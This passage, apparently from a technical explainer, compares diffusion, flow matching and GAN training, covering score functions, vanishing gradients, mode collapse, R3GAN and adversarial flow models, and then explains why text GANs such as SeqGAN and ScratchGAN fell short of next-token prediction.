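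Denoising avoids the problem that LeCun and Misra raised because the system never has to list the possible images. The network outputs one average at a time, and the random noise provides the variety, so running the program again with new noise produces another possible image. This only partly answers LeCun and Misra, who wanted predictive training to produce features useful for recognising images, which a good sampler doesn't guarantee.

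Generating an image by removing noise takes repeated computation. DDPM used 1,000 passes through the network for each image. Karras and colleagues cut this to 35 on CIFAR-10 by using a second prediction to correct the first, which made each step more accurate. Some later systems need only one pass. Karras, Aittala and colleagues also warn in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* that small errors at intermediate steps can accumulate and grow.

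DDPM's sampler adds a little fresh noise after each step except the last. In 2022, Karras and colleagues found that fresh noise helped correct earlier errors, but too much gradually removed detail. Any amount made the results worse with their best-trained CIFAR-10 model, though some still helped on the more varied ImageNet pictures.

### The score

The denoiser's prediction also contains information about probability. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density, the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. For images at noise level σ, Karras and colleagues show that the ideal denoiser gives it directly:

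$$\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma)=\frac{D(x;\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

Moving the noisy image slightly towards the denoiser's average therefore makes it more probable at that noise level. In the +1/−1 example at σ = 2, the bell curves around +1 and −1 merge into a single hump that peaks at 0. At x = 1 the score is (0.245 − 1)/4, or about −0.19, so it points towards the peak at 0. At σ = 0.5 there are two peaks, and at x = 0.6 the score is about +1.5, so it points towards +1.

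Softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. The same calculation for images would need a sum over every possible image, which is impossible to compute. If the density is f(x)/Z, where Z is that sum, its logarithm is log f(x) − log Z. The score is the gradient of this logarithm with respect to the image. Z is the same for every image, so log Z drops out of the gradient, and a network can learn the score without computing Z.

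### A weighted bound on likelihood

Next-token training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the data exactly. A diffusion model can't do this directly, because the probability of an image would require a sum over every possible path from noise to that image. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used a bound on the likelihood instead. Ho and colleagues showed that, apart from terms at the two ends of the path, the bound is a weighted sum of squared errors in the predicted noise:

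$$-\log p_\theta(y)\;\le\;\sum_{t} w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2+\text{other terms}$$

Here t numbers the noise levels, x_t is the image at level t, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise.

The weights w_t make errors count more when the noise is very faint. With the DDPM schedule and its simplest choice of variance, an error at the second of the 1,000 levels counts about 50 times as much as one at the 500th. Ho and colleagues set all the weights to 1, which shifted training towards the harder, noisier pictures. On CIFAR-10 the likelihood bound became slightly worse, rising from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value, but FID improved from 13.51 to 3.17.

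With the full bound, predicting the noise worked about as well as predicting the mean of the slightly cleaner image (FID 13.51 and 13.22, respectively). Training became unstable when the model predicted that mean using the simpler loss with equal weights, so the large gain needed both that loss and noise prediction.

These results show that how well a model compresses images is a poor guide to the quality of the images it generates. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the bits in their model's description of an image encoded details too faint to see. Gated PixelCNN, which predicts pixels in sequence, needed only 3.03 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10, yet it had a poor FID of 65.93.

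Denoising and next-token prediction are still closely related. Ho and colleagues point out that a diffusion process could blank out one position at a time instead of adding Gaussian noise. A network that learned to reverse this process would predict the positions one by one, as an autoregressive model does. They suggest that Gaussian noise may suit images better than masking because it removes information in a more natural order.

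### Flow matching

Flow matching mixes the image and the noise along a straight line. In the version used by Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image):

$$z_t=t\,y+(1-t)\,\varepsilon,\qquad v=y-\varepsilon$$

The network receives z_t and t and learns to predict v, the velocity from noise to image, again by minimizing the squared error. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and repeatedly adds a small multiple of the predicted velocity.

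This changes the recipe less than it seems to, because dividing z_t by t gives y + ((1−t)/t)ε, an ordinary noisy image with σ = (1−t)/t. The halfway point corresponds to σ = 1. The predicted velocity v also gives a predicted clean image, z_t + (1−t)v. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) uses one formula for both methods, in which the ideal prediction is the mean of the plausible clean images. The ideal velocity is also an average, because many straight lines from different noise to different images cross at the same point, and the network can only predict their average direction. The sampling path therefore bends, and sampling still takes several steps. Li and He use 50 by default, each with a correction.

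The image, the noise and the velocity are mathematically interchangeable, but a network may predict one more easily than another. Li and He argue that photographs occupy a small, structured part of the space of all possible pictures, whereas noise spreads through all of it. A network that predicts noise has to preserve all the random detail, while one that predicts the image can discard it.

They tested this by hiding two-dimensional data in a space of 512 dimensions and training a small network with layers only 256 units wide. The network generated reasonable samples when it predicted the clean data and failed completely when it predicted noise or velocity. The same happened with transformers that processed ImageNet pictures in large patches of raw pixels. In early DDPM experiments, Ho and colleagues had instead found that predicting the clean image gave worse samples. They used a U-Net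 on small images, so the best target seems to depend on the network and on how it receives the image.

### From denoising autoencoders to DDPM

Researchers trained networks to remove corruption long before they used them to generate photographs. LeCun and Misra trace denoising autoencoders, which restore a damaged input, to the 1980s, and say Pascal Vincent and colleagues at the University of Montreal revived them in 2008. BERT applies the same idea to text by predicting masked words. Researchers usually trained denoising autoencoders to learn useful features, but *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) showed that these networks also estimate the score.

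Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues turned denoising into a full generative method in 2015, a year after the first GAN. They took from statistical physics the idea of slowly destroying the structure in data, then learning to reverse the process. They tested the method on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, scoring samples with the same rough density estimate that Goodfellow and colleagues had used for GANs. The diffusion model scored 317 bits and the GAN 325 (higher is better), so diffusion started out close to GANs on this simple test. Diffusion attracted little attention for the next five years.

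Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, reached a similar method by estimating the score. Their sampler repeatedly moved a picture slightly along the estimated score and added a little noise. With only one faint noise level, the sampler failed to produce reasonable images because it started far from any training picture, where the network had no data from which to learn the score.

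Song and Ermon found a second problem even when they gave the sampler the exact score. They tested it on two well-separated clusters, one with a fifth of the data and the other with four fifths, and it got the proportions wrong because the score near one cluster contains almost no information about the size of the other. Heavy noise makes the clusters overlap. When Song and Ermon started with heavy noise and reduced it in stages, the sampler got the proportions right, so the noise levels help with coverage of the data as well as sharpness.

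"Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution" (2019) trained one network on photographs at ten noise levels and took 100 sampling steps at each level. Its FID on CIFAR-10 was 25.32, somewhat worse than the 21.7 of SNGAN, a GAN from 2018. Its Inception score, an older measure where higher is better, was 8.87, a record for models without class labels.

DDPM brought the two lines of work together in 2020. It used 1,000 noise levels and shrank the image as it added noise:

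$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. On the DDPM schedule, the image keeps 28 per cent of its original strength at level 500 and 0.6 per cent at level 1,000. The formula lets the training program jump directly to any noise level without simulating the whole chain. Song and Ermon had criticised the 2015 method for needing thousands of steps during training.

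On CIFAR-10, DDPM's FID of 3.17 was much better than Song and Ermon's 25.32. It was only slightly better than the 3.26 of the best GAN trained without class labels, a StyleGAN2, and a version of that GAN trained with labels did better, at 2.67. On larger, 256-pixel-wide pictures of bedrooms and churches, Ho and colleagues described their results as similar to those of ProgressiveGAN, from 2017. Diffusion had caught up with GANs on small images, but it needed 1,000 passes through a network for each picture, compared with one for a GAN.

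## Why is a GAN harder to train?

Next-token prediction and denoising provide a correct answer for every training example, but a GAN's generator gets no correct answer for any particular noise input. As Goodfellow points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator, which keeps changing during training.

### The minimax game

Goodfellow and colleagues defined the contest with a single number, V:

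$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real image, z is random noise, G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. V is high when the discriminator classifies real and generated images correctly. The training program updates the discriminator to raise V, draws new noise, updates the generator to lower V, and repeats.

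To find the best discriminator for a given generator, let p be an image's probability under the data and q its probability under the generator. The image contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. Setting the derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), to zero gives

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

If a picture is three times as likely under the data as under the generator, the ideal discriminator gives it a 75 per cent chance of being real. Substituting D* into V gives the quantity that the generator minimises against this ideal opponent:

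$$V(D^*,G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far each distribution is from their average, m. It is zero when the two are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 (0.693 nats), when they do not overlap. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator's best output is then ½ for every image.

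Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this solution under two strong conditions: the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update changes the distribution q directly. Real training changes a network's parameters instead, which the proof does not cover.

### Gradients that vanish

Suppose that all the real data sit at the number 0 and the generator always outputs θ. If θ is not 0, the average distribution m puts half its probability at 0 and half at θ. Both KL terms are then log(1/½), so the JSD is log 2, whether θ is 10 or 0.001. It drops to zero only at θ = 0. Its slope is zero at every other θ, so it can't indicate which way to change θ to bring the generator's output closer to the data.

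*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) used a version of this example with two parallel lines to argue for a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it is |θ|, which falls steadily as the generator gets closer. With bell curves instead of single points, the JSD flattens more gradually. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) plots it approaching log 2 as two curves move apart, while the Wasserstein distance keeps growing in step with the gap.

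Maximum likelihood does no better on this example, because the KL divergence is infinite for every θ except 0. Language models and diffusion models have protections against this problem that an ordinary GAN lacks. In a language model, softmax gives every token some probability, while diffusion models add noise to the training images, which spreads them out until they overlap with the noise the sampler starts from.

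A GAN's generator usually starts from a noise vector with far fewer numbers than an image has, so its outputs cover only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real photographs probably also occupy a thin surface. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proved that the overlap between two such surfaces is almost always negligible. A perfect discriminator then exists, and its gradient is zero at almost every real and generated image.

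In one experiment, researchers trained DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100 per cent, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the 25-pass generator, whose images were very good. Over 4,000 updates, the gradient that reached the generator shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude. A developer using the original loss therefore has to train the discriminator enough to give the generator a useful gradient, but not so much that the gradient vanishes.

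Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed the weak gradients and proposed the non-saturating loss, in which the generator minimises −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). Both losses push D(G(z)) upwards, but the new one gives the generator the strongest gradient when the discriminator is most confident that its images are fake. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score has size 0.001 under the original loss and 0.999 under the new one.

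Larger gradients are not necessarily more accurate. When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their DCGAN test with the non-saturating loss, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates based on them made the images clearly worse.

In the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score and renamed the network a critic. The critic is trained to score real images as far above generated ones as possible, on average. A Lipschitz constraint prevents the score from changing faster than a fixed rate as the image changes. Under this constraint, the largest achievable gap between the average scores is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions. A better-trained critic gives the generator a more reliable gradient, so developers no longer have to limit the critic's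 training. The critic's loss also tracks image quality, so developers can use it to follow progress.

WGAN enforced the constraint by clipping every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it, since loose limits slow the critic's training and tight ones bring back vanishing gradients. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP), an extra loss term that penalises the critic when the slope of its score differs from 1. On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP trained faster than weight clipping and produced better images. It took longer than DCGAN to reach a similar score, but its score was then more stable.

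### Training that goes in circles

GAN training can fail to converge even when the gradients are good. In ordinary training, a small enough step down the gradient lowers the loss, but a GAN's two networks are playing a game, and one network's step can undo the other's. In his tutorial, Goodfellow called this failure to converge the largest problem facing GANs and illustrated it with the game V = xy.

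The game can be read as a tiny GAN. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator always outputs x. The discriminator is a straight line with slope y, so it gives the generated point a score of xy and the real data a score of 0, with a higher score meaning "fake". The discriminator changes y to raise V and the generator changes x to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take a step of size h at the same time, the new values are

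$$x'=x-hy,\qquad y'=y+hx$$

Squaring and adding these gives x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²), so every step takes the pair further from the solution. With h = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the first two steps lead to (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2). After 100 steps, the pair has circled the solution about one and a half times and is 1.64 times as far from it as at the start. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral, but even with infinitely small steps the pair would circle the solution without getting any closer.

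*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) proved that this tiny GAN also fails to converge with the usual GAN loss. Simultaneous updates moved away from the solution at every learning rate. Alternating updates, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used in 2014, cycled around it without getting closer. The discriminator's slope keeps growing as the generator approaches the data, so it is steepest when the generator reaches the data and pushes the generator past it.

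Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges to the solution if it starts close enough, but the proof assumed that the data is spread smoothly through the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues showed that this assumption is necessary, and photographs probably violate it because they are concentrated on a thin surface within that space. Mescheder and colleagues also found that neither WGAN nor WGAN-GP always converges if the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. The WGAN-GP penalty favours a critic with a slope of 1 even after the generator has matched the data, so the critic keeps pushing the generator away from the solution.

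Their remedy was a penalty that favours a slope of zero. The version called R₁ applies it at real images:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2$$

R₂ applies the same penalty at generated images, and γ sets the strength. In the tiny GAN the slope is y, so with γ = 1 the discriminator's update becomes y′ = y + h(x − y). The extra term, −hy, pulls y towards zero at each step. From the same start and with the same step size, the pair now spirals inwards, and after 100 steps its distance from the solution is 0.8 per cent of its starting value. Mescheder and colleagues proved local convergence for either penalty, including for data on thin surfaces, and trained high-resolution generators on several datasets with little tuning.

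Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits the discriminator's slope by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. No layer can then magnify a small difference between images. *Scaling-based Data Augmentation for Generative Models and its Theoretical Extension* (Koike, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2024) groups it with gradient penalties as a common protection against an overfitted discriminator. Because spectral normalisation limits the slope without driving it to zero at the solution, it protects against sudden large updates more than against circling.

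### Mode collapse

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a generator could collapse too many noise inputs to the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". According to Goodfellow's tutorial, total collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator produces many views of the same dog.

The choice of divergence offers one explanation. Take a dataset of equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a generator that makes perfect dogs and no cats. The average distribution m is a quarter cats and three quarters dogs, so

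$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{3/4}\right)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{3/4}\approx 0.216$$

If a GAN's generator omits the cats from a dataset that is half cats, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the data is 0.216 nats, less than a third of the maximum. Maximum likelihood training instead minimizes the KL divergence from the data, which has no upper limit. It is 6.2 nats if the generator gives cats a total probability of one in a million, 13.1 at one in a trillion, and infinite at zero.

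Arjovsky and Bottou argued that the non-saturating loss has the same weakness. They proved that, against an ideal discriminator, its gradient equals that of KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD. The first term is the reverse KL divergence, which penalises unrealistic images heavily but missing ones only lightly. The second term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. For the generator without cats, the expression comes to only 0.26 nats. *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) adds that a generator trained with this loss may be less likely than one trained with the original loss to recover a mode it has missed.

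In the tutorial, Goodfellow rejects the JSD as the main cause of either sharp images or mode collapse, though he had once thought it explained the sharpness. He gives two reasons. First, GANs trained to minimise an approximation of the forward KL divergence, which maximum likelihood uses, still made sharp images from a small number of modes. Second, GANs often produce fewer modes than their networks can represent, whereas even the reverse KL divergence favours covering as many modes as the network can represent.

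The tutorial instead attributes the difficulty to the order of optimisation. The theory assumes that the generator is optimised against the best possible discriminator (min over G of max over D). Simultaneous updates can behave more like the reverse (max over D of min over G), in which the generator responds to one fixed discriminator. It then does best by mapping every noise input to the single image that discriminator rates most realistic. The discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator moves to another, and the cycle repeats.

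KL-trained GANs did not really test maximum likelihood because, as *Learning Implicit Generative Models by Teaching Explicit Ones* (2018) points out, they estimate the KL divergence from the generator's own samples. A generator that makes no cats supplies no samples from the region where the divergence is infinite, so the estimate is too low and the generator isn't penalised for omitting cats. *A Unified f-divergence Framework Generalizing VAE and GAN* (2022) made a more direct comparison by training one system on handwritten digits with each divergence. The JSD version produced only two distinct digits, while the KL version produced every digit. That system also contains a density estimator, which an ordinary GAN lacks, so the result may not apply to ordinary GANs.

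Goodfellow's other reason still holds, because even a JSD as small as 0.216 nats falls smoothly to zero as the generator adds cats, so a generator that only minimised the JSD would add them. Other experiments also point to the training dynamics. The tutorial describes unrolled GANs, in which the generator's gradient accounts for how the discriminator will respond over its next few updates. Looking ahead ten updates or fewer noticeably reduced mode loss.

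Koike and colleagues observed a collapse while training a GAN on two-dimensional data arranged in eight clusters. Recall was high early in training, then fell sharply. Before the collapse, the discriminator's highest rating moved from cluster to cluster in growing swings. A fixed preference for few modes does not easily explain why a generator would cover the clusters and then lose them. The divergence probably plays a more limited role. A likelihood loss would severely penalize the first missing cluster, whereas a GAN's loss does not.

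### R3GAN

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combined remedies for circling and collapse in one model, R3GAN. The usual loss scores real and generated images separately, so the discriminator can separate all the real images from all the generated ones with a single boundary. The generator can then fool it by moving every generated image just across that boundary at one place. R3GAN uses a relativistic loss, which scores each generated image against a real one through the difference D(G(z)) − D(x). This keeps a boundary near every real image. Earlier researchers had proved that the relativistic loss has no local minima in which the generator omits modes, although gradient descent can still fail to find the solution.

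Huang and colleagues therefore added the R₁ and R₂ penalties and tested each part on Stacked MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in combinations that form 1,000 equally common modes:

| Loss | With R₁ only | With R₁ and R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual GAN loss | Training diverged | 693 modes |
| Relativistic loss | Training diverged | 1,000 modes |

The two penalties together made training stable, and the relativistic loss then restored the missing modes. R3GAN covered every mode without using a likelihood, which supports Goodfellow's view that mode collapse has causes other than the choice between JSD and maximum likelihood.

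The convergence proof does not guarantee that training will work. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss converges locally with either penalty alone, but with R₁ alone it diverged early at every strength they tried from 0.1 to 100. The theorem applies near the solution, and a new generator starts far from it. The evidence that training succeeds with both penalties is experimental.

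Stable training made it possible to remove StyleGAN2's many special tricks and modernise its convolutional networks. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, after a short training run, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52. Removing its tricks raised this to 12.46, adding the new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modernising the networks lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement came from the architecture, though the older loss might not have trained the new networks stably.

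After full training, R3GAN's FID on these faces was 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 2.09 in one pass, while the diffusion model of Karras and colleagues scored 2.23 in 79 passes. R3GAN's discriminator used no ImageNet-trained features, so its FID does not have the bias that improves some other GANs' scores. Its recall on ImageNet was 0.59, well above the 0.48 of a deeper version of BigGAN and slightly below the 0.63 or so of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet pictures or on text prompts.

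### No fixed answer for each noise input

*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that this kind of loss was still not enough for a standard transformer. The paper attributes the problem to the adversarial objective, which requires the generated images, taken together, to match the data but doesn't specify which image each noise input should become.

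Ten noise inputs can be paired with ten equally likely images in 3,628,800 ways, all of which produce the right distribution. With continuous noise, the number of pairings is infinite. The pairing a generator learns depends on its starting weights and on randomness in training, and Lin and colleagues argue that the generator keeps drifting between pairings. Flow matching and next-token prediction don't leave this choice open. In flow matching, the average velocity at each point has one correct value, and in next-token prediction, the training text determines the correct probabilities.

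Their solution adds one term to the generator's loss, the squared distance between the noise and the image made from it:

$$L_{\text{OT}}=\mathbb{E}_z\,\tfrac1n\lVert G(z)-z\rVert^2$$

Here n is the number of values in the image, and the noise must have the same number. Suppose the noise inputs are −1 and +1 and the data are −2 and +2. Sending each input to the nearer value gives an average squared distance of 1, and swapping them gives 9. The term selects the pairing with the smallest average squared distance among all those that reproduce the data. This pairing is called the optimal transport map, and with Gaussian noise it is provably unique. In a one-dimensional test, generators trained with the term learned the same map from different random starts, while ordinary GANs learned different maps.

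The main test trained both networks on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, in a latent space, using the Diffusion Transformer's architecture with minimal changes. The ordinary GAN diverged at all three penalty strengths, even with the relativistic loss and both gradient penalties, and its FIDs were between 172 and 178 after 20 epochs (passes through the data). The best setting with the transport term reached 53.9 after the same number of epochs. If the term was too strong, the generator tended to return the noise unchanged, so the team reduced its strength during training. After 100 epochs, this schedule gave an FID of 8.51, compared with 29.4 when the strength stayed constant.

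The largest standard model, with 28 layers, reached an FID of 2.38 in one pass. That result used data augmentation for the discriminator and guidance from a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Without either, the FID was 3.98, still better than the 8.30 that an unguided flow-matching model with the same architecture and latent space reached in 250 passes. Lin and colleagues also ran the generator's 28 layers four times in a row and trained the result as a single 112-layer network. It scored 1.94, slightly better than the 2.02 of a four-step version with the same number of parameters and compute per image.

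These results show that the transport term stabilised the transformer, but they don't prove that training had failed because of drift between pairings. The term could also have helped by giving the generator a gradient that doesn't depend on the discriminator, or by discouraging it from mapping many noise inputs to one image. R3GAN's generator is equally free to choose its pairing, and it trained stably with convolutional networks. The transformer GAN of Hyun, Lee and Heo also trained without a transport term, although it used a modified transformer and a discriminator with pretrained features. The freedom to drift therefore seems to make training harder but not impossible. Adversarial flow models also needed extra techniques against vanishing gradients, and the largest one used 1.88 times the training compute of AlphaFlow, a rival one-step method without a discriminator.

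## Why did GANs not produce language models?

An image GAN learns because the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly so that the picture looks more real. Text doesn't allow slight changes. A generator that has written "harbour" can't move 1 per cent of the way towards "port", because no token lies between them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) credit Goodfellow with this point in *SeqGAN* and present what they believed was the first GAN for sequences of discrete tokens. Dozens of researchers worked on text GANs over the next few years, but next-token prediction stayed ahead.

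### A score instead of an answer

The generator in a text GAN usually has the same form as a language model, so it generates text by sampling one token at a time. A small change in the generator's parameters changes the token probabilities smoothly, but the sampled token either stays the same or changes to a different one, so the discriminator's score has no useful gradient with respect to those parameters.

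Some researchers gave the discriminator the generator's full list of probabilities instead of sampling from it. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) describes a character-level Wasserstein GAN of this kind. But a discriminator can distinguish real text from the generator's lists of fractions without learning anything about language, because real text is represented as lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

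Most text GANs used reinforcement learning instead. The generator writes a text x, the discriminator's score serves as a reward R(x), and a formula called REINFORCE gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[R(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\bigl[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

Texts with high rewards become more probable, and no gradient has to pass through the discriminator. But the generator learns much less from each training example. In the earlier case, four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the second is correct. Next-token prediction raises the second token's score and lowers the other three every time. With REINFORCE and a reward of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, three draws out of four produce no update. Subtracting the average reward means that drawing a wrong token lowers its score, but the update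 still contains no information about which token would have been better.

The discriminator may also give a single reward for a whole sentence. If each token in a 20-token sentence had a one-in-four chance of being acceptable, all 20 would be acceptable in only about one sentence in a trillion. Discriminators can give partial credit, but early in training they can easily reject everything, which makes the rewards nearly equal.

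De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training language GANs from Scratch*, show how the two methods are related. If the reward is the ratio of a text's probability under the data to its probability under the generator, REINFORCE becomes maximum likelihood:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

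An ideal discriminator D would give this ratio as D/(1 − D), so a text GAN could in principle follow the same gradient as a language model. In practice, the discriminator has to learn the ratio, and an untrained generator almost never produces the texts for which the ratio is high. Maximum likelihood training takes those texts directly from the training data.

### The case against next-token training

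Researchers accepted these difficulties because they thought next-token prediction had a serious flaw, called exposure bias. During training, a language model predicts each token from real text, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output. One odd word puts it in a context unlike any in the training data, where it may make another mistake. If a model made an error on 1 per cent of tokens, 39 per cent of 50-token passages and 99 per cent of 500-token passages would contain at least one error. A GAN's generator trains on its own output, so it doesn't have this mismatch.

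An earlier remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaced real tokens in the training context with the model's own predictions. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this objective is inconsistent, so a model may not learn the right distribution even with unlimited data. Huszár also argued that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective if the aim is natural-looking samples, and gave a theoretical explanation of why adversarial training produces them.

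The exposure-bias argument applies only to imperfect models, since a perfect next-token predictor would make no errors to accumulate. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that a model with enough capacity can match the training distribution even if it trains only on real contexts. In practice, the argument therefore depends on how well an imperfect model copes with unfamiliar contexts, and researchers had little evidence on this. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) noted that the field had no common measure of exposure bias and that the gains from adversarial training might have other causes. Later work, cited in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023), found that language models can partly recover from their own errors.

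### SeqGAN

SeqGAN's generator was an LSTM, and its discriminator was a convolutional network that scored complete sequences. Yu and colleagues first trained the generator with ordinary maximum likelihood, then trained the discriminator to distinguish the generator's output from real sequences, and then began adversarial training.

The program used Monte Carlo rollouts to give each token its own reward. After choosing a token, the generator completed the sequence several times, and the discriminator's average score for the completed versions became that token's reward. This works like judging a chess move by playing out many games from the resulting position. It takes a lot of computation because every token needs several completions.

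Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on artificial data from an LSTM with random weights, called the oracle. Because the oracle assigns a probability to any sequence, they could measure how plausible the generated sequences were. SeqGAN scored 8.736, and a model trained by maximum likelihood scored 9.038 (lower is better). They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether poems were by people or machines. The experts attributed 54 per cent of SeqGAN's poems to people, compared with 42 per cent of the maximum-likelihood model's poems and 60 per cent of real poems.

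Both tests ignore variety. A generator that wrote one excellent poem over and over would do very well on either.

### The temperature sweep

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) tested whether text GANs had improved or had only traded variety for quality. A user can make the same trade with any language model by lowering the sampling temperature α, which divides the logits before softmax is applied. At α = 0.5, token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 become about 0.72, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03, so the model picks likely tokens more often. As α approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1.

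This adjustment, which needs no further training, was enough to beat the published GANs on SeqGAN's oracle test:

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last model has the best score but is useless, because it repeats a single sequence. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve instead of a single point. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model is the better choice whatever balance of quality and diversity the user wants.

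Most of the official GAN programs they tried were prone to extreme mode collapse, so to give GANs a good chance, they built their own with the best ideas from several papers. They ran 300 trials to tune it, six times as many as for the likelihood model. The likelihood model still did better on a collection of news sentences, across the whole quality-diversity range. It also beat the GANs on the artificial data, except for a method called cooperative training, which matched it but has an objective close to maximum likelihood.

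The best GANs in the search had the smallest learning rate and a long maximum-likelihood warm start, so adversarial training had changed them least. Output variety dropped sharply when the adversarial stage began. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training on discrete data. However, their evidence on exposure bias covers only short texts. The news sentences were at most 50 tokens long, and errors should accumulate more in longer passages.

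### Training without a warm start

If the best text GANs were barely altered language models, their results showed little about what an adversarial objective could do alone. To test this, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained ScratchGAN without a maximum-likelihood stage, although its best version used fixed word vectors that other researchers had trained on text.

ScratchGAN's discriminator read each sentence from left to right and gave a reward after every token, so training needed no rollouts. Large batches of 512 sentences or more averaged out much of the noise in the gradient and helped more than any other change. Regularisation kept the discriminator from memorising the training sentences. Over 50 runs with different random seeds, training never diverged or collapsed.

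On the news sentences, ScratchGAN had a Fréchet embedding distance (a text version of FID) of 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a model like SeqGAN but without its warm start. On Wikipedia sentences, it did slightly better than maximum likelihood on this measure, although other scores suggested that the likelihood model's output was more varied. Caccia and colleagues cite these experiments as further support for maximum likelihood, but the results are mixed.

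The gap in perplexity was much larger. On news sentences, the likelihood model scored 42 and ScratchGAN scored 154, or about 1.9 extra bits per word. This comparison favours the likelihood model, which was trained to minimise perplexity, but ScratchGAN's samples were also often incoherent. One begins "I didn't know how to put him up to the floor among reporters".

In ScratchGAN's best news model, a reward one token later counted for only 23 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward three tokens later for about 1 per cent. ScratchGAN therefore worked best with feedback almost as local as that of next-token prediction. This weakens one of the original attractions of text GANs, their ability to judge whole sentences.

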